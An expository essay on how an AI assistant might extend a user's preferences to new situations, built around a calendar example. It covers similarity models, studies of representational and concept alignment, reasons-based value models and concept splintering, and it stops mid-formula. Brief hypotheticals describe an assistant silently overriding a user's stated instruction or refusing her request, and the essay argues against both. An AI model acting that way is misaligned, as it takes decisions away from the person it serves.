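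Suppose Tel Aviv and New York share features worth 6. Tel Aviv has other features worth 2, and New York has others worth 10 because people know more about it. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of Tel Aviv to New York is 6 / (6 + 1.6 + 2), or 0.63. The similarity of New York to Tel Aviv is 6 / (6 + 8 + 0.4), or 0.42. The second figure is lower because New York's distinctive features are weighted by α when New York is the subject of the comparison, and by the smaller β when Tel Aviv is.

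The asymmetry also appears when people generalize. In a 1975 study by Lance Rips that Poth describes, people were more willing to generalize a disease from a typical species to an unusual one than from an unusual species to a typical one. If preferences work similarly, the woman's refusal of ordinary meetings gives an assistant some reason to refuse an odd one, such as a meeting held on a walk. Her refusal of the walk would, on its own, give it less reason to refuse ordinary meetings. A single distance between the two kinds of meeting couldn't capture this difference, because it would be the same in both directions.

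The rule that a direct route can't be longer than an indirect one is also a problem. A call from her father at nine in the evening is like a colleague's call at nine, since both interrupt her at the same hour. The colleague's call at nine is in turn like one from the same colleague at noon. If both distances are short, the father's evening call can't be far from the colleague's noon call, yet the two have almost nothing in common.

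Tenenbaum and Griffiths's Bayesian model, which adds up the hypotheses that contain a new case, can produce these asymmetries without any special assumption about attention. It calculates the probability that y has a property given that x has it, and such probabilities usually change when x and y swap places. If a die lands on three, the number is certainly odd, but if the number is odd, the chance that it is three is only one in three. The model's formula has the same form as Tversky's ratio, with hypotheses in place of features. Poth argues that the model unites two patterns in how people generalize but leaves open what similarity is, because the hypotheses could come from a map, from lists of features or from something else. This leaves a practical gap for an assistant, because someone still has to supply the hypotheses.

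### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman, who invented grue, thought it was empty to call two things similar without saying in what respect. Any two things share some property, so everything is similar to everything else. Counting shared properties doesn't help if any set of things can be a property. Among twenty invitations, any two belong together to 2^18 sets, or 262,144, whether they are nearly identical or as different as any two in the group. To get a useful answer, we have to choose which properties count, and in doing so we already decide most of what we wanted to learn from similarity.

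Scholz explains how conceptual spaces avoid this result. Their properties are regions of a map, so most arbitrary sets don't qualify, and the choice of dimensions supplies the respect. Context can also change how much each dimension matters. A common formula for this is

d(a, b) = w₁|a₁ − b₁| + w₂|a₂ − b₂| + …,

where each w is the weight of a dimension and the weights sum to one. Take a colleague's call at eight that the woman has refused. The hospital's call differs from it by one unit in hour and, say, four in sender. Another call from the same colleague, at four in the afternoon, differs by four in hour and none in sender. If hour has a weight of 0.9, the hospital's call is 1.3 units from the refused one and the afternoon call is 3.6. If hour has a weight of 0.2, the distances are 3.4 and 0.8. The same three calls thus support opposite conclusions about which new call to refuse.

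Tenenbaum and Griffiths illustrate the effect of context with the numbers 60, 30 and 50. If these are hormone levels measured in three healthy patients, 47 is more likely than 80 to be healthy, because it falls within their range. If a teacher gives the same numbers as examples of a mathematical concept, 80 is the better guess, because it is a multiple of ten like the other three. The size principle explains part of this. There are ten multiples of ten up to 100 but 31 whole numbers from 30 to 60, so three examples favor the multiples by (31/10)³, or about 30 to 1. That advantage doesn't sway a doctor, who gives the multiples hypothesis almost no probability to begin with because bodies don't regulate hormones in round numbers. Which similarity matters depends on what the doctor and the pupil already know about their subjects.

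This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, but now the difficulty is choosing the weights. Poth objects that a distance model with freely adjustable weights can fit almost any judgment, so its success no longer supports the claim that similarity is distance. The assistant has a similar problem, because it can explain all the woman's decisions by choosing weights afterwards but needs the weights before she decides.

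Gärdenfors also proposed conceptual spaces as a solution to Goodman's riddle about grue. This might work on a map with color on one axis and time on the other. Suppose one emerald is green a year before time t and another is blue three years after it, so that both are grue. The point halfway between them is blue-green and falls a year after t, when only blue things are grue, so grue is not convex. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could use those as the ends of an axis, and on that map grue would be convex. Scholz concludes that Gärdenfors describes which concepts people use in their predictions but doesn't justify using them, which leaves the riddle roughly where Goodman had left it. He adds that a concept can be natural in Gärdenfors's sense and refer to nothing, as "orc" does.

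That weakness matters more for predictions about emeralds than for preferences. To predict what the woman would call a meeting, an assistant needs her categories, whether or not they correspond to anything deeper. If they both used the same bad categories, the assistant could still carry out her wishes as she meant them.

### Whether a machine's map matches ours

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two minds or systems judge the same things to be similar. There is reason to expect people and machines to differ in these judgments. Ilievski and colleagues point out that people commonly generalize by forming abstractions and concepts. Machine learning researchers often use "generalization" to mean that a model still performs well on data from a new domain, which it could do using distinctions no person would draw.

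Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity more as people do helps a system learn what people value. They wrote fifty short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, or no longer bringing wine to game nights because the host is a recovering alcoholic. Two hundred people in the United States rated the similarity of the 1,225 possible pairs, with more than twenty ratings per pair. Another two hundred rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty, compassion and enjoyability.

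The researchers then took similarity scores for the same pairs from twenty language models, including GPT-4 and several much smaller ones. They gave each set of scores to a simple learning program as a fixed measure of how similar the actions were. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to that action's average human rating. Only 25 of the fifty actions appeared in this phase. In a second phase, the program chose among the other 25 and could no longer learn, so it had to rely on how similar they were to the first 25.

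The models' scores matched people's only loosely. GPT-4 came closest, with a correlation of 0.40, and the weakest models managed 0.06. Still, the program tended to choose higher-rated unseen actions when it used scores that matched people's more closely. For morality, the correlation between the closeness of the match and the average rating of those actions was 0.63. For the other scales apart from difficulty, it ranged from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.61 for integrity. The correlations were weaker while the program was still learning, from 0.08 to 0.36, which makes sense because feedback can make up for poor scores. Wynn and colleagues also gradually blended human scores into the models' scores, and performance improved as the human share grew. This makes it less likely that the models that matched people better did well for some unrelated reason.

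Human similarity didn't always help. For difficulty, meaning how challenging an action was, a closer match with people went with slightly lower scores on unseen actions (−0.24), though the researchers report that this wasn't statistically significant. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. As a control, they rewarded the program for choosing actions with long descriptions. In the learning phase, it earned an average of 80.4 with a map that compared descriptions by length and 70.2 with a map made from people's ratings. When the reward was for morality, it earned 80.0 with the human map and 44.1 with the length map. On unseen actions, the human map did a little better even when the reward was for length, 48.3 to 44.3, but the length map's results varied greatly with how the researchers split the actions.

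The control experiments also used people's own similarity ratings, so they show how well a learner can do when its judgments of similarity match people's exactly. The program chose an unseen action rated below 50 about 3 times in 1,000 for fairness, but about 410 times for compassion and 398 for enjoyability. Goodman could have predicted some of this unevenness. Two actions can be equally unfair while only one of them is cruel, but the survey asked people how similar two actions were without saying in what respect, and the program used the same answers for all ten scales.

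Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models choose the actions directly, in addition to supplying similarity scores. Most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, and the correlation between how closely they matched people and how much reward they earned fell to 0.1. The task was already too easy for chat models that are now well out of date. It can still help show how a similarity map affects learning, but it can't measure how much today's models would gain from a better one.

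### Inferring what a person has noticed

Besides disagreeing with a system about how alike two options are, a person may act on a simpler picture of the situation than the system has. Someone standing in a bicycle lane probably hasn't noticed the lane, but a system that assumes everyone sees it could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that a system has to work out which concepts a person is using before it can infer what she values. They call agreement on these concepts *concept alignment*.

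Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person knows how the world works. When Rane and colleagues infer her reward R from her path ζ, they add a second unknown, T̃, which stands for how she thinks it works:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

They also give an upper limit on how much performance a system can lose by ignoring the difference. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between T̃ and the real world, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. The last factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore reduce performance much more in tasks where distant consequences matter.

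To test the idea, they used small mazes in which a walker heads for a pink goal or a yellow one. Blue blocks stand in the way, but some have lighter squares, called notches, that the walker can pass through. A walker who prefers pink but hasn't noticed the notches will go to yellow whenever the blocks enclose the pink goal. In the hardest scenario, such a walker reached pink in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only the reward confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while one that also considered whether the walker had noticed the notches got the preference right.

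One hundred people watched the same paths and answered the same questions. In the hardest scenario 70 percent identified the preference correctly, and in the other three at least 98 percent did. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program and 0.757 with the program that considered only rewards. Each correlation rests on only four scenarios, so the difference between them means little by itself. The instructions had told people that walkers might overlook the notches and that this could make a goal seem out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such a hint, but not that they would suspect a missing concept without one. The joint program had a similar advantage, because the researchers had built the possibility of unnoticed notches into it.

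The lesson applies to the woman's calendar. For years she declined evening meetings and never sent a program in her place. A system that assumed she had always known about stand-ins would count each refusal as evidence that she dislikes stand-ins. But she couldn't have sent one, so her refusals aren't evidence of whether she likes them.

### Teaching a robot which differences matter

One way to give a system a person's map is to ask her directly what is similar to what. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, did this for a robot arm that carries a mug across a table. A person watches three of the arm's movements and picks the two that are most alike. Two movements may look quite different and still both keep the mug low over the table and away from the laptop. A network then learns to place the movements on a map. For a pair A and P that the person put together and a third movement N,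 training reduces the quantity

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

which is zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least the margin α. Only afterwards does the robot ask which movements the person prefers, and it learns that preference on the finished map.

The separation is useful because the same map can be used for different preferences. Two people might both care about height above the table, but one wants the robot to carry a favorite mug low in case it falls, while the other wants the arm kept high because steam from dinner is confusing the robot's sensors.

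In simulation, the method recovered the features that mattered better than any of the alternatives did, given enough questions. With 100 questions about the simulated arm, it did no better than a random map, and its advantage became clear only with several hundred to 1,000. Maps learned from preferences alone often did worse than random ones, apparently because they had picked up accidental features of the training preferences.

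Bobu and colleagues then tried the method with ten people, most of them with technical backgrounds, who answered 100 similarity questions each. The map built from their answers predicted the true features twice as well as a random map, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The map also worked about as well for a person whose own answers the researchers had left out, so people may be able to share a map. Some people struggled when two features changed at once, because they had to decide which difference was bigger, which is close to deciding which feature they care about more. The researchers had also told everyone in advance that the features that mattered were distance from the table and distance from the laptop, and they acknowledge that they had almost engineered the map they were trying to discover.

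Later work addresses the weights. A kitchen robot's owner may want it to keep away from the stove, but the distance hardly matters when the stove is cold. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the owner's preference for safety stays the same here and only the importance of a feature, the distance, changes. Their method learns a *calibrated feature* for each ordinary one. The calibrated feature for distance takes in the distance from the stove along with everything else the robot can measure, and returns an adjusted value, which should be the same at any distance when the stove is off. A person trains it by comparing two scenes and saying in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference.

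With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many questions about preferences as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only five or ten such questions, it was up to 15 percent more accurate. These figures exclude the earlier questions about features, though the researchers gave the alternatives an equal number of training questions. The advantage was largest when context affected a single feature that the person could name, and smaller when context affected all three features in the task. The learned features also had flaws. In some scenes, distance from the stove still mattered after someone had turned it off.

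In a study with twelve people, participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their wishes than the uncalibrated ones. The ratings rose until about 50 questions per feature and then leveled off. When asked how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six had five different views. When asked about the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own variant. A robot may be able to learn from a shared map that sharpness and distance are related, but it would have to learn from each owner how the two combine.

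A calendar assistant could use the same idea. The woman's wish for rest stays constant, but the hour of a call matters less if a hospital is calling. The method could learn that the caller changes how much the hour matters, but only if someone had listed the hour as a feature.

### Agreement on familiar cases

All of these methods check a system's map against people's judgments of cases that someone has already collected. One might object that the assistant needs the map for new cases, and that agreement on the collected cases doesn't show the map will match people's judgments of new ones.

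The objection is right as a matter of logic. The woman's forty refused calls form 780 pairs. Suppose the calls, which all came from colleagues, differ only in their hour. A map that records only the hour and a map that records both hour and sender will then give the same distance for every pair. The correlation between the two maps will be 1, even though they give completely different results for a call from the hospital.

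Wynn and colleagues provide a way to see how much this matters in practice. In their mathematical model, a learner predicts the value of a new action from familiar ones, weighted by similarity. In the simplest case there are two familiar actions with scores y₁ and y₂, both equally similar to the new one, and the prediction is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s),

where c is the similarity between the new action and each familiar one, and s is the similarity between the two familiar ones. With scores of 70 and 80, c = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the prediction is 60. If the learner underestimates s by 0.2, the prediction rises to about 69. If it underestimates c by the same amount, the prediction drops to 40. Mistakes about how new cases relate to old ones do more harm than mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other.

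Their experiment supports this. The table shows the correlation between how well a model matches people and the program's average score on unseen actions. The first column measures the match only on pairs of familiar actions, and the second on pairs of one familiar and one unseen action.

| Scale | Match on familiar pairs | Match between familiar and unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.53 | 0.77 |
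| Morality | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.48 | −0.06 |

Agreement on familiar actions gives some information about unseen ones on every scale except difficulty. It is a weaker guide than agreement across the divide between familiar and unseen actions, and the experiment probably understates the gap. The unseen actions were new to the program but not to the people who rated them. Researchers drew all fifty actions from the same category of one collection and divided them at random, so the two halves were alike, and none of the actions was as new as a stand-in that attends meetings.

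An assistant could try to measure the more useful kind of agreement by asking about the new case. It might ask the woman which two of these are most alike: an ordinary meeting at eight, a meeting at eight that a stand-in attends for her, and a recording she can watch the next day. If she pairs the stand-in's meeting with the recording because neither takes up her evening, her old instruction probably doesn't cover the stand-in. But she might just as sincerely pair the stand-in's meeting with the ordinary one because her colleagues will treat both as her attendance. The assistant would then learn little about whether she minds a stand-in at eight.

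## Second answer: extend the reasons behind the preference

On the second answer, a preference applies wherever the reason behind it applies. The assistant therefore has to know why the woman gave her instruction to tell whether it covers the stand-in's meeting. If she wants her evenings free so that she can rest, the instruction covers anything that would stop her resting, even if it is nothing like a meeting, but not a meeting that leaves her rested.

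The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the fullest statement of this view in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025).

### Values that a person has never shown

People care about far more outcomes than they ever act on, so a system has to predict the rest of their preferences from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had one there, so a system that learned only from his behavior would have no record of that preference.

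In his notation, V(o) is how much a person values an outcome o, meaning how she would judge it if she encountered it, so she can value things she has never thought about. Her behavior reveals V for only a limited set of outcomes, and mistakes about the others matter more as a system becomes able to affect more of them. A very powerful system would have to predict correctly how she values catastrophes that have never happened, whereas a program that picks the next song only has to predict how she values songs.

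One solution is to use other people's reactions. Spotify can predict that someone will enjoy a band she has never heard, because people with similar listening histories enjoyed it. De Font-Reaulx thinks this won't work everywhere. Many outcomes depend so heavily on one person's circumstances that other people's reactions are a poor guide, and no one has yet reacted to an unprecedented outcome.

A stand-in program in the week it goes on sale is a better example of the second problem than the scorpion, since plenty of people have met scorpions and written about it. A system could still look up how people feel about recordings or secretaries, but it couldn't tell from the correlations which precedent is relevant.

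Correlations can also seem the wrong basis for a decision even when they lead to the right one. Medical ethicists have debated this problem in software that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. The original proposal relied on broad demographic variables. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* defends a newer version that uses information about the individual. Some critics hold that a prediction should rest only on information that the patient would accept as relevant to her own preferences, and others hold that a machine can't appreciate her reasons at all. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* adds that even a prediction from extensive personal data differs in kind from a preference that the patient has formed, reflected on and authorized. This objection also applies to guessing at her reasons, since she hasn't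 authorized those guesses either.

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal starts from how people predict what strangers want. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion threatens it.

### Putting a number on a reason

An outcome can matter in itself, through what it leads to, or both. De Font-Reaulx writes the total as

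V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value, which it has apart from its effects, and each xᵢ is another outcome that o makes more or less likely. The impact on any one of them is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)],

where ¬ means "not". This simplifies to [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)], or how much x matters multiplied by how much o changes its probability.

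In his example, Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and its absence 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Her expected value is −10 with the vaccine and −40 without it, so vaccination is worth +30. If she were already immune, it would be worth 0 because it wouldn't change her risk. A sore arm might add an intrinsic value of −2, making the total 28 if she isn't immune and −2 if she is, so an immune Miriam would rather skip the vaccine.

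The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine causes. Suppose nurses get vaccinated more often than other people and also catch more flu. Learning that a stranger is vaccinated might then raise Miriam's estimate of the stranger's risk, even though the vaccine lowers that risk. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks how likely x would be if someone intervened to make o happen.

The sum can also count the same effect twice. If 40 of flu's 100 points come from the work she would miss, and missed work is also listed as a separate outcome, the formula counts it twice and vaccination comes out at 42. The list should contain only direct effects, or the sum should count each effect only at its intrinsic value.

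Anyone who knows these links can reason along them in both directions. If we know that Miriam dislikes flu and trusts the vaccine, we can infer that she wants the vaccine. If we only see her getting vaccinated, we can infer that she wants the vaccine, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. We can then predict that she would prefer to sit away from a coughing passenger, even though choosing a seat does not resemble getting vaccinated.

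An ordinary utility function can't support this inference, because it records how much Miriam values each outcome but not which outcomes she values as a means to others. De Font-Reaulx worries that inverse reinforcement learning would lead an assistant to conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might book her an injection after she was already immune, and would have no reason to move her away from the passenger. It would extend her preference too far in the first case and not far enough in the second, both because it hadn't learned why she wanted the vaccination.

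### Two reasons for a free evening

The same method applies to the woman's instruction about evenings. Suppose a meeting is worth 5 to her because the work gets done, and she wants her evenings free for only one reason. Either she wants to rest, and a tired next day is worth −50, or she wants time with her children, and missing it is worth −50. If she wants rest, a meeting at eight that raises the chance of a tired day by 0.5 is worth 5 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. The other figures below use similar guesses about how much each meeting would change the risk.

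| Meeting | Value if the evening is for rest | Value if it is for her children |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in the evening, everyone at home | −20 | −35 |
| Eight in the evening, children at their grandparents' | −20 | +5 |
| Three in the afternoon, during the school play | +5 | −40 |
| Stand-in at eight, with notes to read by morning | −10 | +5 |
| Nine in the morning in Tokyo, when the children expect a call | +5 | −10 |

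The two reasons lead to the same answer for an ordinary evening, the only kind the assistant has seen, and to different answers in every other case. The school play is the most striking case, because she said nothing about afternoons and any measure of similarity to the evenings she refused would probably miss it. If she has both reasons, the losses add up and all five meetings come out negative.

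The hospital's call would tire her as much as a colleague's, so her reason for wanting free evenings counts against putting it through. The assistant should put it through anyway because she also values her father's care, which is unrelated to why she gave the instruction. To decide when a preference applies, the assistant therefore has to know both the reason behind it and what else she cares about in the new case.

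Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models extend preferences in this way in *Towards Natural Personalization*. They used GPT-4.1 to invent 100 users, each with ten preferences that came up in conversation and three more that someone could infer from those. For example, a user who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products might also favor natural cleaning supplies. The seven models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave worse answers when they had to infer the preference. Adding a sentence that reminded them to review the user's past preferences helped, and five of the seven then scored higher on the inferred preferences than they had on the original ones without the reminder. These models seem to have been able to make many of the inferences but didn't make them unprompted.

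The users were fictional, so a language model's judgment determined which extension was correct. A real person who buys cruelty-free mascara may clean her bathroom with bleach and see no conflict. Reasons can also affect what a model learns in the first place. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on identical cheese preferences extended them differently.

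### Choices do not reveal their reasons

One objection is that the assistant can't see reasons. Rest and children explain Miriam's forty refusals equally well, and so do explanations that contain no reasons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a trivial reward that fits any behavior perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If Miriam gets vaccinated in 95 percent of flu seasons, this reward predicts that she will keep getting vaccinated at the same rate even after the vaccine stops working, because nothing in the reward refers to flu.

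Habit and inattention add to the difficulty. In the model of *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

attention × difference in value + pull of the default.

Suppose the woman declines 90 percent of evening invitations, which is log-odds of about 2.2. Perhaps she gives each choice her full attention (1) and values declining 2.2 points more than accepting. Perhaps she has no preference, and her calendar program suggests "decline" by default, with a pull of 2.2. Or she may value accepting 1 point more, but with attention of only 0.2, that preference offsets just 0.2 of a default pull of 2.4 toward declining. Observing her responses to more invitations of the same kind wouldn't help us tell these three explanations apart.

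Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if nothing is known about how rational a person is, any reward fits her behavior, given a suitable account of how she turns wants into actions. If she keeps her evenings free, she might want free evenings and act sensibly, or want evenings full of meetings and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since they argue that in any reasonable programming language the second explanation is about as simple as the first, and some absurd ones are simpler. Seeing her in more environments doesn't help either, unless the assistant assumes something about how she chooses.

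The reply to the objection starts with that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share assumptions that an assistant could use. Once the assistant assumes that she is roughly sensible, it can learn from a change in her circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. For example, if she starts accepting calls at eight during a week when the children are at their grandparents', rest was probably not the main reason.

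She can also explain herself, and an assistant can suggest explanations for her to correct. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that nobody thinks a student chose Brown over Penn State because it comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard preference model can't rule that out. They had a language model list plausible reasons for choosing between films, or between actions in a moral dilemma, and condensed the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or privacy. In each study, about 450 people made twenty choices each. Among those who only made choices, a model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

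Random directions are a weak baseline. A standard statistical method that keeps the ten directions along which the options vary most, without using reasons, predicted choices as well as the named reasons did for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. Naming the reasons therefore improved predictions only a little, but it let people correct the reasons. Other participants saw the reasons that the model had inferred from each choice and could keep or remove them. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films (−0.7). When participants could instead adjust how much each reason mattered to them, accuracy rose by 2.3 and 2.6 points, respectively.

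People preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every case, even the one where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. So the woman may endorse an explanation that predicts her choices poorly. The choices used to test the predictions were also of the same kind as the ones the model had learned from, so the studies don't show how well a person's stated reasons carry over to something as new as a stand-in.

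### Reasons come to an end

David Hume described what happens when we keep asking a man for reasons. He exercises for his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. "This is an ultimate end," Hume concluded, "and is never referred to any other object." De Font-Reaulx quotes the passage in support of his view, but it also shows a limit of that view. The purpose behind a preference determines how far the preference extends, but an ultimate end has no further purpose. If the woman simply enjoys her children's company, the assistant has no deeper reason to use in deciding whether a video call counts as company.

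One reply is that ultimate ends are broader than the preferences they support. Someone who hates pain will hate it from a scorpion, a burn or a machine that doesn't exist yet, so an assistant that knows this one value can predict many of that person's preferences. It still has to judge what counts as pain, but it has fewer such judgments to make.

How much this helps depends on how many ultimate ends people have. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies which find that calculations of expected value best explain people's motivation. These studies support the claim that people value some things as means to others, but they don't show that the list of ultimate ends is short or that an observer could recover it. A supporter may want Liverpool to score for no further reason, and an assistant would have to ask separately about every other club. De Font-Reaulx's talk *Evidentialism about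 Reward* (2026) is about what, if anything, in people corresponds to a reward function, so where the chain of reasons ends is still unsettled even for him. When someone likes a thing for no further reason, such as black coffee, an assistant has little to go on except resemblance between cases. A mistake about an ultimate end would also do more damage than a mistake about one preference, because it would spread to everything that depends on that end.

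### Reasons that rest on mistakes

De Font-Reaulx raises a third problem himself. A man smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Suppose the pleasure is worth 10 to him and a serious illness −1,000. If he thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by 0.001, he values it at 10 − 1, or +9. If it really raises the risk by 0.1, its value is 10 − 100, or −90. The formula uses the person's own probabilities, so it gives +9, and an assistant that followed it would buy him cigarettes. An assistant that used the true probability would refuse, and the man would be right to complain that he had asked for cigarettes.

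De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open, but his way of representing values helps with it. It separates what the man wants from what he believes, so an assistant can see that the error lies in one belief and tell him. If the assistant had only a ranking of his preferences, with cigarettes near the top, it would have no belief to correct. If the man reads the evidence and still wants to smoke, the assistant has learned that he values his health less than it thought, or that he doesn't trust the evidence.

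Telling the person is also safer than acting on the correction silently. Suppose the woman believes that evening meetings ruin her sleep, but months of data from her watch show no effect. If the assistant revised that belief for her, it would stop treating her sleep as a reason to decline and start accepting evening meetings. Her evenings would fill up because of a calculation she had never seen and a watch that may be wrong. The assistant should show her the data and keep declining until she changes the instruction. If she can't be reached and the harm is serious, it has to weigh how sure it is that she is mistaken.

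### What a purpose leaves out

An assistant that replaces a preference with its purpose can lose something even when its beliefs are correct and it has the right purpose. Scott Alexander's *Diseased thinking* (2010) provides an example. People often disagree about whether obesity or alcoholism is "really" a disease, and Alexander proposes asking instead what the label is for. One of its uses is to decide who gets sympathy and who gets blame. He suggests deciding that directly, so that we condemn people for a condition only if condemnation would reduce it enough to be worth the hurt, and otherwise sympathize. By this rule, we might scold a lazy person, because that may get him out of bed, but not a cancer patient, because scolding doesn't cure cancer.

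In *Go west, young man!*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) replies that this principle is compelling but isn't the one people started with. Some people do sympathize with the sick because they object to pointless harm. Many others learned in childhood to treat sympathy for the sick as a requirement in its own right, and for them the new rule discards part of what they value. If a diabetic keeps skipping her insulin and would stop if her family shamed her, Alexander's rule may favor shaming her, even though the childhood principle requires kindness. The rule also gives no reason to sit with a dying man who will never know that anyone came, since leaving him alone wouldn't condemn him.

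People sometimes defend a ritual by pointing out that it binds a community together. Armstrong asks whether they would cheerfully give it up if television or Facebook games did that better. If they wouldn't, they value the ritual for more than that. The assistant could similarly ask the woman whether she would mind meetings on Thursday evenings if she had every Friday off and slept well. If she would, rest isn't her only reason. She may have another, or she may value a free evening for itself.

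In De Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome can have intrinsic value, r(o), even if it is also useful, so sympathy for the sick can have value beyond the harm it prevents. It is a mistake to assume that one good purpose accounts for everything. Psychologists have studied how people weigh a rule's purpose against its wording, and an assistant would have to weigh instructions in a similar way. Armstrong accepts that people's values are messy and that losing some of them may be worthwhile, but he wants people to notice the loss and decide whether to accept it. In the calendar example, the woman should make that decision.

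Even if the assistant allows that she may value something for its own sake, it still has to work out where that value applies. If part of what she wants is simply a free evening, the assistant has to know whether nine in the morning in Tokyo counts as an evening, and whether her evening is free while a program attends a meeting in her name.

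## Third answer: rework the concepts the preference is built on

When the woman asked for free evenings, attending a meeting meant giving up the hour, hearing what people said, being available for questions, and sharing responsibility for what the group agreed. Nobody had to decide which of these made it attendance, because they always came together. Her stand-in program separates them, since she keeps the hour but her colleagues may still hold her to whatever the meeting decides. It is now unclear whether she attended, and therefore whether her instruction covers the case.

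On the third answer, the assistant should notice that the concept no longer fits the situation and revise it before applying the preference. Resemblance isn't enough to guide the revision, because the stand-in's meeting is like an ordinary one in some respects and unlike it in others. Her purpose may help, but people state their purposes in concepts that can also stop fitting. If she wants the evening for her children's company, and a program can one day keep them company in her voice, the concept of company might need revising too.

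### Preferences drawn on a map

In *Go west, young man!*, Armstrong argues that people form their preferences by exploring a small territory, making a mental map of it and growing attached to the concepts on the map. One of his examples is a nationalist who puts his country above all others. The nationalist may have only a vague idea of what his country is, since it involves land, citizenship, language, ethnicity and perhaps some ideals, but in ordinary times these coincide well enough. For a Croatian communist who was loyal to Yugoslavia, they stopped coinciding in the 1990s. He could side with Croatia, with what remained of Yugoslavia or with communism, and his earlier patriotism didn't determine which.

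The title comes from a parable. A dying parent gives you an old map and a compass and tells you to go west. The map is incomplete, and the compass's west differs slightly from true west. Where the parent grew up, going west also suggested adventure and riches. Neither of you knows that the world is round. For the first few hundred miles, none of this matters. Further on, the riches may lie to the south, and if you keep going west long enough, you will return to where you started.

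The usual difficulty in learning a preference is that the assistant lacks information the person has. The woman, for example, may know that she would want the hospital's call. In the parable, the parent had no view about what to do on a round world, so even a complete record of the parent's wishes would not contain one. An assistant needs to tell these situations apart, because asking more about what someone has always wanted helps only if there is an answer to find.

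### How a concept comes apart

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features that a concept groups together stop occurring together, so its label fits less well. They think this can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because each one stands for a collection of correlated features. Their main example is death, which people before the twentieth century defined as the heart stopping. That was easy to check, and the other signs of death reliably came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart without killing her. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally go by brain death, and they will have to change the definition again if someone learns to rebuild brains.

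*Concept extrapolation* is the response to splintering. It means extending a concept to the new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong sketched a formal version in a podcast interview from 2022, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Applied to a learned preference, it goes roughly like this:

1. The system describes the world with a set of features and records how likely they are to occur together.
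2. It meets cases that these features describe badly, and adopts a new set.
3. It translates the old features into the new ones and checks which of the old regularities still hold. A physicist who starts to describe a gas as atoms can recover the simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature, but finds that some kinds of atom depart from it.
4. It looks for ways to restate the preference in the new features that agree with the old version wherever the old description worked.
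5. If these restatements agree about the new cases, it uses them. If they disagree, the preference has splintered too.

Suppose that attending an evening meeting costs the woman 20 points and the work it gets done is worth 5. Let L be 1 if the meeting lists her as attending and O be 1 if it occupies her for the hour. Then

cost = 20 × [a·L + (1 − a)·O]

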